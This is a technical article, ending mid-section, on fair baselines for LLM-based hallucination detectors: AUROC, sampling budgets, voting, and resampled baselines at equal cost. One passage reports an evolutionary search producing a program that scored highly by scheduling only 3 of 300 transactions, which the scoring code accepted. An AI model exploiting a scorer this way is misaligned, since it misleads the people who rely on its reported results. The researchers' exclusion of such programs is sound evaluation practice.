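# Fair baselines for LLM-based detection: equal sample budgets and baselines rerun on the same model

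## Detectors, baselines and what a comparison claims

Large language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements (hallucinations), unsafe text or plain errors, and researchers have built many automatic methods for catching them. A detector is a procedure that scores an item, such as a model's answer, for how likely it is to have some fault. Many detectors compute that score by querying a language model, called the underlying model, often several times per item. To show that a new detector works, researchers compare it with a baseline, a simpler or earlier method, on the same test items. How much the comparison proves depends above all on how many times each method queried a model and which model it queried, details that are easy to overlook.

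Suppose a team builds a detector for false answers. The detector asks a large model ten sceptical questions about each answer and averages the ten replies. The baseline is a judge, a language model prompted to give a verdict or a score on a text. The team runs the judge once per answer, using a smaller, older model. The detector scores eight points higher, and the team concludes that sceptical questioning catches false answers.

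The team's questions may improve detection, but the team changed the questions, the number of calls and the model all at once, so its result cannot show which change caused the improvement. An average of ten replies is steadier than a single reply, whatever the questions are, so the plain judge might have gained just as much from ten runs. The improvement could also come from the large model's greater knowledge, in which case asking that model one plain question would have been enough.

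### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A score becomes a decision when someone picks a threshold and flags every item above it. For example, suppose a labeller, meaning the rule, model or person that decides the true label, has marked three answers as false and three as true. A detector gives the false answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the true ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three false answers, a true positive rate of 2/3, and one of the three true answers, a false positive rate of 1/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises the true positive rate to 1 and leaves the false positive rate at 1/3. Raising it to 0.65 instead reduces the false positive rate to 0, but the detector still misses one false answer.

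Since the two rates change with the threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, which doesn't require choosing one. The AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random faulty item above a random sound one, so on a small set one can calculate it by counting pairs. Suppose a detector gives three false answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false answer has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

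AUROC counts a tie as half a win, which matters for judges. If the same detector reported only "flag" or "no flag" at the 0.5 threshold, four pairs would be wins, four would be ties and one would be a loss. The AUROC would drop to 0.67 even though no decision had changed. A baseline that answers yes or no is therefore at a disadvantage against any detector with a graded score.

### How the standard detectors work

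The detector that needs the least computation uses probabilities the model has already computed. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns each token a probability given the ones before it. Sequence log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. With the sign reversed, it serves as a fault score, where a higher score marks a less probable and therefore more suspect answer. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores −ln(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), about 1.02. Longer answers tend to score higher because they have more tokens, so perplexity averages the score over the tokens and then exponentiates, which gives about 1.41 here. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) sets out both formulas. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds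 for the plain sum, computed on one greedily decoded answer, in which the model takes the most probable token at every step. Neither score needs an extra call to the model, but both need token probabilities, which some commercial services don't reveal.

With P(True), the model is asked whether its own answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to "True" is the confidence score, and a low score marks a suspect answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a plain version with one extra call, and another in which the model sees five sampled answers to the same question (responses drawn from the model with some randomness) before assessing one of them. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used P(True) as a baseline and showed the model ten sampled answers, along with up to 20 worked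 examples with correct labels. So P(True) in a results table can mean one extra call or eleven. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) lists it at two passes through the model, which fits the plain version, with one pass to write the answer and one to assess it.

A single judge is more flexible, since any model can score any text for any fault in one call. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) write the judge's score for an answer *a* as J(*a*), or as J(*a*, *r*) when the judge also sees a reference answer *r*. Checking against a reference answer is much easier, but it suits a labeller better than a detector, which normally doesn't have one.

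*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) assumes that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while invented details change from one attempt to the next. The detector, also called SelfCheckGPT, draws further samples with the original prompt (20 in the paper's experiments) and checks each sentence of the original answer against each sample. The paper tests five ways of checking. One uses a small classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another or contradicts it, and averages the probability of contradiction over the samples. Another asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, scores "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and averages the scores. Asking a language model takes a lot of computation. The test passages had about eight sentences each, so checking them against 20 samples took about 160 further questions per passage.

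Semantic entropy compares the samples with one another. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore don't count as disagreement. The detector's score is the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers spread. The standard version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. A discrete version counts the answers instead, so it doesn't need access to probabilities.

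Say the question is when a certain bridge opened, and the ten answers fall into clusters of seven, two and one. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Ten answers score 0 if they all have the same meaning and ln 10, about 2.30, if each has a different meaning. A model that gives the same wrong year ten times also scores 0, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address such consistent errors.

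Besides generating the ten samples, the detector has to check which answers share a meaning. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) point out in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* that the number of these checks grows with the square of the number of answers. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for the checks, while most of the answers came from smaller open models such as LLaMA 2 and Mistral. Their detector therefore used a second model that the P(True) baseline did not. This may have mattered little, because GPT-3.5 only compared meanings, but a table of scores does not show the difference.

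The simplest way to use repeated samples is self-consistency, which asks a model the same question several times and keeps the most frequent answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models reason step by step, then took a majority vote over the final answers, ignoring differences in reasoning. They drew 40 samples per question and compared the result with a single greedy answer. In the bridge example, self-consistency keeps the year with seven votes, and its vote share of 0.7 can also serve as a confidence score. Semantic entropy also reflects how the other three votes are split. If they went to three different answers, the leading share would still be 0.7, but the entropy would be 0.94 instead of the example's 0.80. Both methods use the same ten samples, so comparing how well they catch errors tests the idea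 behind semantic entropy rather than the effect of extra samples.

Judges can also work in groups. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) defines a jury as three or more judges combined by taking a majority vote of their verdicts or averaging their scores. The panel of Verga and colleagues has three models from different companies, each scoring alone. In a debate, the judges also read each other's arguments. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert and asked them whether a text supports a claim. Each copy gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and gave a second verdict. A fixed rule then combined the votes.

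The table gives the calls that each detector makes to score one answer that already exists.

| Detector | Calls per answer | Also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-likelihood | 0 | Token probabilities |
| P(True), plain | 1 | Token probabilities |
| P(True) with ten sampled answers | 10 samples and 1 question | Token probabilities |
| Single judge | 1 | |
| SelfCheckGPT, checking by prompt | 20 samples, then 20 questions per sentence | |
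| Semantic entropy | 10 samples, then meaning checks | A model that judges entailment |
| Panel of three judges | 3 | Three models |
| Debate of three judges over two rounds | 6 | |

### Three claims a comparison may support

The weakest claim a comparison can support is that one complete system scored higher than another. This claim requires testing both systems on the same items, with the same labels and metric, and using a test set large enough to distinguish the difference from noise. The systems may use different models and budgets, provided the paper says so. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on 200 questions per model, but each model answered only 5 to 12 questions correctly, too few to statistically distinguish any detector's lead.

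Ji makes a claim of this modest kind about a comparison much like the invented one. It compared a debate that used six calls to GPT-5.5 Chat with a single call to GPT-5 mini. Across six benchmarks, the debate's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points higher to 4.4 points lower, with two reliable gains, one reliable loss and three inconclusive results. Ji calls this a "system-level comparison" and does not attribute the gains to debate. That caution seems right, because the largest gain disappeared when a single reasoning model replaced GPT-5 mini as the baseline. GPT-5 mini had scored 76.8 percent on that benchmark, while the reasoning model scored 90.9 percent, which was higher than the debate's score.

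People who propose a method usually want to make the stronger claim that their idea helps at an equal budget. This requires a matched-budget comparison, in which both sides use the same underlying model and the same amount of some stated resource per item. Ji identifies the missing control as a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge with identical prompts, settings and evidence. That control would match the model but would still compare six calls with one. To credit the exchange of arguments, one would also want a vote over six independent GPT-5.5 Chat verdicts.

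The worry is older than language-model detectors. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) argued that researchers too often combine several changes without testing which one produced the gain. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran three elaborate programming agents on a standard set of 164 coding problems. They compared the agents with a baseline that called the model again, with a little more randomness each time, whenever its code failed the example tests. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than the baseline, and one of the agents cost over 50 times as much. The paper argues that accuracy alone cannot show progress, because "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying" can raise it.

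*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared test bench for detectors with much of the necessary control built in. It generates and labels each response once, draws five samples per input, and gives the same five to every sampling-based detector. This removes differences in model, responses and labels. Budgets still differ between a detector that uses five samples and one that uses none, so the paper also reports running time.

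A third claim, which matters to someone choosing a detector for a product, is that one system is better to deploy. Kapoor and colleagues separate this engineering question from the scientific one and say that cost in dollars is the relevant measure here. The systems compared can use different underlying models, since the buyer is free to pick the model too. The number of calls is not decisive. The panel of Verga and colleagues made three calls where its rival, a GPT-4 judge, made one, but still cost seven to eight times less because its models were small. The comparison does need to include the obvious cheap alternatives, because if one plain question to the large model works as well as the ten sceptical ones, the buyer would be paying for nine unnecessary calls.

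Speed and access also matter. Mittal and Mittal consider an engineer whose application runs on a phone and cannot generate twenty samples per query. A deployed detector also runs at one threshold, on whatever mix of items its users send, and AUROC accounts for neither. If the toy detector, at its threshold of 0.5, receives 300 answers of which only three are false, then at the same rates as before it flags two of the false answers and 99 true ones.

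## How extra samples raise a detector's score by themselves

A detector's gain from repeated calls depends on how it combines the replies and how often the model repeats the same mistake. Simple probability models show both effects and predict how much a baseline would gain if its calls were repeated and combined in the same way.

### Averaging

Suppose a judge rates answers on a continuous scale, with higher scores for more suspect answers. Each score is the sum of a class mean, item noise and sampling noise. The class mean is higher by Δ for faulty answers. Item noise, with variance b, is the judge's consistent error on a particular answer. For example, the judge may rate a true claim about an obscure subject as suspect on every call. Sampling noise, with variance w, changes from one call to the next.

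Averaging n calls leaves Δ and b as they were and divides w by n. If the noise is normally distributed, the averaged score of a random faulty answer minus that of a random sound one has mean Δ and variance 2(b + w/n), since both answers contribute noise. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(Δ / √(2(b + w/n))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove the underlying result, that two normal distributions with the same spread give an AUROC of Φ(δ/√2), where δ is the distance between their means in standard deviations.

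With Δ = 1, b = 0.25 and w = 1, one call gives an AUROC of 0.736, five give 0.854 and ten give 0.884. More calls cannot raise it past 0.921, because the item noise remains. A team that compared the ten-call version with the one-call version could report a gain of about 15 points, even though both versions use the same idea, prompt and model.

A team could even report a gain for a worse prompt by giving it more calls. Suppose a new prompt separates the classes slightly less well than the old one, with Δ = 0.9 and the same noise. It scores 0.859 with ten calls, while the old prompt scores 0.736 with one. With ten calls each, the old prompt scores higher, at 0.884 to 0.859.

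Sampling noise in real judges is large but varies by task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts on a task went against the majority for that task, but the median was only 4 to 6 percent and the worst case was 56 percent. Some of this disagreement came from the order of the two answers, which varied between trials. A majority vote needed 11 samples on average to have a 95 percent chance of matching the 50-vote verdict. The answers in each pair were close in quality, so verdicts on ordinary test items may well be steadier.

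Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls randomness) to zero does not reduce w to zero either. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran an unchanged GPT-4.1 judge at temperature zero on 500 prompts. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2 percent of the prompts. A baseline run once at temperature zero may therefore still be noisy on individual items, whose scores determine AUROC.

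### Voting and repeated mistakes

Many judges return only a verdict, and the natural way to combine verdicts is a majority vote. Suppose one call flags 70 percent of faulty items and 20 percent of sound ones. If errors are independent, a majority of nine calls has a true positive rate of

Σ C(9, j) · 0.7^j · 0.3^(9−j), summed from j = 5 to 9,

which is about 0.90. The same sum with 0.2 in place of 0.7 gives a false positive rate of about 0.02. A mediocre judge seems to have become a good one.

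*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) models repeated calls on one prompt as independent draws, each with the same probability p(x) of a positive reply. This is reasonable for a single item, but errors are not independent across a test set. Because p(x) differs between items, a call is more likely to be wrong if another call on the same item was wrong. As the number of calls grows, the majority verdict converges on the one the model is more likely to give for that item, whether or not it is correct.

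A small example shows how this caps the gain. Suppose three quarters of the faulty items each have a 0.9 probability of being flagged on any call, and the rest have a 0.1 probability. The average is still 0.7. Suppose also that one eighth of the sound items have a 0.9 probability and the rest 0.1, which averages 0.2. A majority vote of nine calls now flags 75 percent of faulty items and 13 percent of sound ones, instead of the 90 and 2 percent it would flag if every item had the average probability for its group. More votes change almost nothing, because each call is more likely to be wrong than right on a quarter of the faulty items.

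Measured correlations are often higher than the 0.5 or so in this example. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled each judge repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs of answers. The correlation between errors on the same item was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five.

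Yang and colleagues also tested a formula that allows for the correlation ρ. It treats the judge's accuracy on each item as a draw from a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where the mean p is the judge's overall accuracy and s = 1/ρ − 1. When ρ is high, most draws fall near 0 or 1, so the judge is nearly always right on some items and nearly always wrong on others. On LLMBar, this formula's predictions differed from the juries' observed accuracy by a median of 0.008, compared with 0.078 for the independence formula. For the judge with rates of 0.7 and 0.2, the formula predicts that nine votes with a correlation of 0.7 improve those rates only to about 0.71 and 0.19.

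Voting can also lower accuracy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges decide whether a research report or a coding agent's work meets a written requirement. On the coding items, three votes raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 0.6 points over one vote, but nine votes lowered it by 3.6. The model tended towards the correct verdict on 80.2 percent of the requirements, and voting brought its accuracy on those close to 100 percent. On the other 19.8 percent, its accuracy fell from 10.5 percent with one vote to 4.4 percent with five and zero with nine. The zero is automatic because the researchers sorted the requirements by the same nine runs, but the steady fall before it matches the theory. Most of the other five models gained from voting, by up to 4.5 points on coding and rarely more than about one point on research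 reports. Most of the gain came within three to five votes.

Using different models as judges weakens the correlation without removing it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

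n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With an error correlation of ρ = 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

The same formula applies to the averaging model. The correlation between two calls on one item is b/(b + w), or 0.2 with the numbers above, so ten calls are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and unlimited calls to five. At a correlation of 0.95, which is within the range of the Qwen3 judges, five calls are equivalent to barely more than one. The benefit of extra samples therefore has to be measured on the model and data in question, and a reader cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant from a published result.

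### From one verdict to a graded score

Repeated verdicts also produce fewer ties, and AUROC counts each tie as half a win. A single yes/no verdict gives one operating point, which is a pair of true and false positive rates. Its AUROC is the average of the true positive rate and the share of sound items left unflagged. For the judge with a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, that is (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75.

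Three verdicts per item give a count of flags from 0 to 3, which ranks items on four levels. If errors are independent, the AUROC of the count is 0.90. Reducing the same verdicts to a majority vote gives a true-positive rate of 0.78, a false-positive rate of 0.10 and an AUROC of only 0.84. The count scores 15 points higher than a single verdict, and about six of those points come from keeping the count instead of reducing it to a yes or no. A detector that reports a vote share keeps that six-point advantage over a baseline that takes the majority vote of the same number of calls.

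A detector can sometimes get a graded score without extra calls. Gulati and Wunder asked a model whether its answer to a maths problem was correct, then scored the reply both by the YES or NO it wrote and by the probability it had assigned to YES. On a set of school maths problems, the written verdict had an AUROC of 0.703 for Gemma 3 and 0.582 for Qwen2.5, while the probability had 0.848 and 0.873. Using the probability therefore raised AUROC by up to 0.29 with the same model, prompt and call. For this reason, Gulati and Wunder did not use the written verdict as the baseline for their own detector, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

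If a judge answers without reasoning first, the share of YES verdicts over many repeated calls approaches the probability it assigns to YES. One call that returns token probabilities can then replace many calls that return only a verdict. If the judge reasons before its verdict, the probability reflects only that one chain of reasoning, and repeated calls may still add information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found a similar benefit for judges that give ratings or compare two answers. The probability-weighted average of the possible verdicts was more accurate than the single most probable verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

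### Flagging on any call, or only on all of them

Some detectors flag an item if any of K calls flags it. If each call flags an item with probability p and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With ten calls, a false positive rate of 2 percent becomes 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent. Recall, another name for the true positive rate, rises by the same formula, and it rises even for a detector that knows nothing. If a procedure flags 2 percent of items at random, ten runs of it will catch 18 percent of the faulty items, nine times as many as one run. They will also flag 18 percent of the sound ones. (The same arithmetic affects published success rates for attacks on models, which, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, can mix single attempts with the best of many.)

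This is why recall figures are comparable only at equal false positive rates. If the one-call judge from the averaging example has its threshold set to flag 2 percent of sound items, it catches 12 percent of faulty ones. Lowering the threshold until it flags 18 percent of sound items raises its recall to 50 percent with no extra calls. A ten-call detector with an 18 percent false positive rate therefore has to beat 50 percent, not 12 percent. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) makes the same point about automated code review, where a reviewer can reach any recall by blocking more, and reports its own auditor's 30 percent recall only alongside the 16 percent false positive rate.

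The at-least-one, majority and unanimous rules are all thresholds on the same count of flags. The table shows each rule applied to nine independent calls by the judge with rates of 0.7 and 0.2.

| Rule | Calls that must flag the item | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1 of 9 | above 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Majority | 5 of 9 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Unanimous | 9 of 9 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |

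Real detectors show the same trade-off, though less sharply. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) looked up scientific references in three databases to find invented ones. Flagging every reference missing from at least one database caught 83.5 percent of the invented references but also flagged 72.9 percent of the genuine ones. Flagging only those missing from a majority of the databases lowered these figures to 41.7 and 20.1 percent, and flagging only those missing from all three lowered them to 25.1 and 4.9 percent. All three rules used the same lookups, so reporting only recall, the share of invented references caught, could make the same evidence look more than three times as good.

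*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that a single run of its hallucination check found 36 to 41 percent of 59 confirmed hallucinations, while three identical runs together found 71 to 80 percent. Only about 12 percent of the hallucinations caught appeared in all three runs. The paper presents repetition as a practical way to raise recall, and it may be. But the audit that confirmed the hallucinations covered only questions the check had flagged, so the 59 exclude any hallucinations that every run missed, and the true recall is probably lower than these figures.

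In a test by the security company Snyk, repeated runs mostly added doubtful findings. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) scanned the same code five times with each of several language models and compared the findings with those of Snyk's own scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs, compared with only 22 of the 161 that did not match. A rule that accepts any finding from at least one run would report all 319, half of which match the scanner's. A rule that requires a finding to appear in all five runs would report 156, of which 86 percent match, and would lose only 24 matching findings. Snyk sells the scanner used as the reference, and some unmatched findings may be genuine bugs, so the 86 percent figure does not measure precision. True findings were stable across runs here but unstable in the cardiology test, so neither rule is better in general.

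Combining any two imperfect detectors also raises recall unless they are identical, as *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes. In its test, two reviews by one model found 64 of 150 known errors, while one review from each of two models found 85. The comparison is fair in one respect, because both sides used two calls, and it favours the second model. But the two models together still found fewer errors than independent reviewers with the same individual recall would have found.

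The effect of requiring unanimity depends on what the judges must agree about. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, built juries from six open models to review database queries written by language models. A jury accepted a query only if every member called it correct. This is the same as flagging a query when at least one member objects, so it raises both the true and false positive rates for faults, whereas requiring unanimity to flag a query would lower them.

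Ullah and Serwadda collected 492 queries, ran each on ten databases to check whether it was correct, and tested every possible jury of one to six members. They scored each jury by Youden's J, the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of wrong queries it accepted. The best single judges scored just under 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60 percent of the wrong ones. The best juries of two or three did slightly better. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones.

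The paper recommends small unanimous juries over a single judge, which is sensible advice for a team that fears wrong queries more than extra human review. The results are weaker evidence that juries discriminate better. Most of the change as juries grow is that they become stricter, and a single judge with a graded score could do the same by changing its threshold. The choice of models also mattered at every jury size, and juries that included the two strongest models were often near the top. Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority voting, and they ran every model at temperature zero, so the study doesn't show what repeated samples from the best judge would achieve.

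### What a fair test should look for

These models imply that a baseline must use the same number of calls as the detector and combine the results in the same way. If the detector averages ten graded scores, the baseline should do the same. A majority vote would give the baseline coarser output, and an at-least-one rule would give it a different false positive rate.

They also imply that one value of n is not enough. The table compares the plain judge from the averaging example with two invented detectors. Detector A has a quarter of the judge's sampling noise (w = 0.25). Detector B has the same sampling noise as the judge but less item noise (b = 0.10). Each entry is the AUROC a method gets by averaging its calls.

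| Calls per item | Plain judge | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.736 | 0.841 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| 10 | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| No limit | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.987 |

At one call, A scores much higher than B. At five, the two detectors score the same, and each beats the judge by about five points. At ten, A scores lower than B. A's lead over the judge disappears as the number of calls grows, because its method only provides the improvement that calling the judge repeatedly would also provide. A can still be useful, since one call to it is as accurate as four calls to the judge. B's lead grows because it corrects mistakes that the judge would repeat on every call.

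## Building a resampled baseline at the same budget

A resampled baseline runs a simple method, such as a single judge, repeatedly until it has used the same budget as the method under test, then combines the results. The budget can be measured in calls, tokens, dollars or seconds, and the choice of measure may change which method performs better.

### What to hold equal

Suppose three detectors use the same model to check the same 500-token text. A plain judge reads the text once, reasons for 200 tokens and gives a score. In a debate, three judges each do the same, then each reads the text again with all three verdicts and writes another 200 tokens. The third detector asks ten short questions about the text, one per call, and gets a one-token reply to each. The table shows how many runs of the plain judge would match the budget of each of the other two detectors.

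| Resource held equal | Judge runs that match the debate | Judge runs that match ten short questions |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 6 | 10 |
| Generated tokens | 6 | 0.05 |
| Total tokens, read and written | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Money, if writing a token costs five times as much as reading one | 7.2 | 3.4 |

The debate reads 4,800 tokens and writes 1,200. Matching budgets by calls or generated tokens favours the debate, because neither measure counts the extra tokens it reads. Matching generated tokens also heavily favours the detector that asks ten short questions. It writes only ten tokens, so a baseline with the same limit could not complete even one verdict. Counting generated tokens works better for tasks such as maths problems, where a model writes much more than it reads. Most detectors mainly read, so matching total tokens or money usually gives a fairer comparison.

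Repeated sampling can be faster than debate because its calls are independent and can run in parallel. With enough hardware, ten runs of the judge take about as long as one, while the debate's second round can't start until the first finishes. This advantage disappears on a phone that handles one call at a time. Buyers care most about money, but prices change. A paper that reports tokens read and tokens written separately lets readers calculate the cost at their own prices.

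Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how much the choice of budget unit matters in evolutionary search, where a model keeps editing the best programs it has found so far. Researchers usually compare this method with a baseline that writes the same number of programs independently. In 600 logged runs, an evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent one about 4,000 to 6,000, because the editing prompts include earlier programs and grow during the search. With equal numbers of programs, evolution therefore used about six times as many tokens. Matching the number of calls did not equalize token use either, because later calls used more tokens than earlier ones.

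Matching tokens instead of programs changed the results less than the factor of six suggests. Across 15 combinations of task and method, evolution scored on average 1.09 times as high as the baseline with equal numbers of programs, and 1.07 times as high with equal tokens. Independent sampling had nearly stopped improving, so extra attempts added little. One evolved program scored five times as high as the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions, which the scoring code accepted. Oved and colleagues made their largest correction by excluding such programs, which reduced evolution's advantage to 2 percent.

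### Costs that are easy to miss

Researchers can overlook the samples a baseline uses when another part of the experiment has already drawn them. In their audit of detectors for small models, Mittal and Mittal calculate a lexical baseline from the word overlap between the original answer and five sampled answers, the same number that semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT use. They report that it did about as well as those two detectors, and describe it as requiring "no stochastic sampling". The baseline avoids the entailment checks but needs just as many samples, so an engineer building for a phone would gain much less from it than from a baseline that needed no sampling.

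A similar problem affects a table in the OpenHalDet benchmark. Li and colleagues timed each detector on up to 100 items from each of four datasets. Most detectors that needed five extra samples took 434 to 453 seconds, nearly all of it for sampling. SAR, which weights the samples by how closely they agree in meaning, is listed at 5.1 seconds, close to perplexity at 4.5, even though the same table says it also uses five extra samples per item. SAR probably reused stored samples, and in deployment it would have to generate its own.

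Semantic entropy also requires entailment checks between answers. Checking every pair of n answers in both directions takes up to n(n − 1) checks, which is 20 for five answers, 90 for ten and 380 for twenty. An implementation that compares each new answer with one member of each existing group needs fewer. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, measures compute in passes through the language model. It lists semantic entropy at five passes and a detector built on an entailment classifier at zero, so it doesn't count the classifier's own computation. That is a reasonable approximation for a small classifier, but it would be a poor one for the original semantic entropy experiments, which used GPT-3.5 for the checks.

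Failed and unfinished calls also cost money. In the evolutionary searches, each program took 1.3 to 1.8 calls on average, because some calls failed and others only steered the search. *BOSS* (2026), which proposes a way of sampling and choosing answers within a token limit, counts every token the model reads or writes in both stages. It also counts the tokens in answers that parallel methods start but never finish.

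Some detectors need training, which happens only once, so its compute belongs in a separate column from the compute used per item. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports compute this way for a detector trained on a model's internal activity. Each use takes 2.3 times as much compute as writing the answer without a detector, compared with 10 times for SelfCheckGPT with ten samples. The SelfCheckGPT figure equals its number of samples, so it leaves out the compute for checking each sentence against them.

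### From a pool of replies to a cost curve

Running the baseline separately at every budget would be expensive. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, instead drew 16 replies per question and used them to estimate the baseline's accuracy at eight budgets from 1 to 16 samples. Separate runs would have needed 52 replies per question. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the baseline K times on every item at a fixed, non-zero temperature. Store each reply and its token counts.
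2. For each n up to K, draw n stored replies per item without replacement, combine them and score the whole test set. Repeat the draw many times and average the results.
3. Plot the average score against the average cost of n replies.
4. Run the new method on the same items and measure its actual average cost.
5. Find the baseline's score at that cost, using a straight line between the two nearest points on the curve.
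6. Subtract the baseline's result from the method's on each item, then average the differences.

The second step works because any n of K independent replies have the same distribution as n fresh ones. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) proves that the average over all subsets of size n is an unbiased estimate of the result that n fresh samples would give. The proof covers any fixed, bounded scoring rule that ignores the order of the replies, including averages and majority votes. For majority voting, the paper also gives a way to calculate this average exactly from the count of each answer, which was usually faster than scoring 2,000 random subsets. Random subsets are still good enough for most purposes. Mirzaei used 200 at each budget, and repeating the analysis with different random subsets changed no estimated difference by more than 0.36 points.

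Drawing with replacement returns each reply to the pool, so a subset can contain the same reply twice. Ciosek and colleagues used this method to test semantic entropy with a pool of 100 replies per question. The chance of at least one repeat in ten draws is

1 − (100 × 99 × … × 91) / 100¹⁰ ≈ 0.37.

When samples are drawn with replacement, a repeat adds no information, and semantic entropy counts it as another answer that agrees. For a baseline that averages scores, ten draws with replacement from a pool of 100 reduce noise as much as 9.2 fresh samples would. With a pool of 16, a repeat is almost certain, and ten draws reduce noise only as much as 6.4 fresh samples would. Drawing with replacement is therefore a bigger mistake for small pools, where it would make the baseline look noticeably worse than it is.

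When replies are drawn without replacement and n equals K, there is only one possible subset, so the right-hand end of the curve depends on a single set of replies. The pool should therefore be larger than the largest budget of interest. If a method's budget exceeds the pool size, the researcher should collect more replies instead of extrapolating the curve.

The researcher should calculate AUROC separately for each draw, then average the AUROCs. Averaging each item's score over the draws first would undo the resampling, because the average over all subsets of size n equals the average of the whole pool. The baseline labelled "one call" would then have the accuracy of K calls.

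The stored records must also contain the replies themselves. Gui and colleagues describe a question with 20 sampled answers, eight of them correct. A majority vote over nine answers drawn from this pool is right 20.5 percent of the time if the 12 wrong answers all agree, and 97.8 percent if they all differ. The two cases look identical in a log that records only "right" or "wrong". Similarly, a detector's log must contain every raw score, because the result of averaging the scores can't be computed from yes or no verdicts.

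The straight line in the fifth step slightly favours the new method. If n₁ and n₂ samples cost c₁ and c₂ and score a₁ and a₂, the estimate for a method with cost c is

a₁ + (a₂ − a₁)(c − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁).

Baseline curves usually rise quickly and then flatten, so the true curve lies a little above this line.

Comparing methods item by item removes noise from differences in question difficulty, but only if both methods answer every question. In an early run of Mirzaei's experiment, 151 requests failed because eight long solutions did not fit into one prompt. Long solutions mostly came from hard problems, so the remaining questions were easier. On one benchmark, a single solution from the smallest model was correct on 67.9 percent of the remaining questions but 47.3 percent of the full set. Mirzaei reran the failed requests before comparing the methods.

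### Methods that choose their own number of calls

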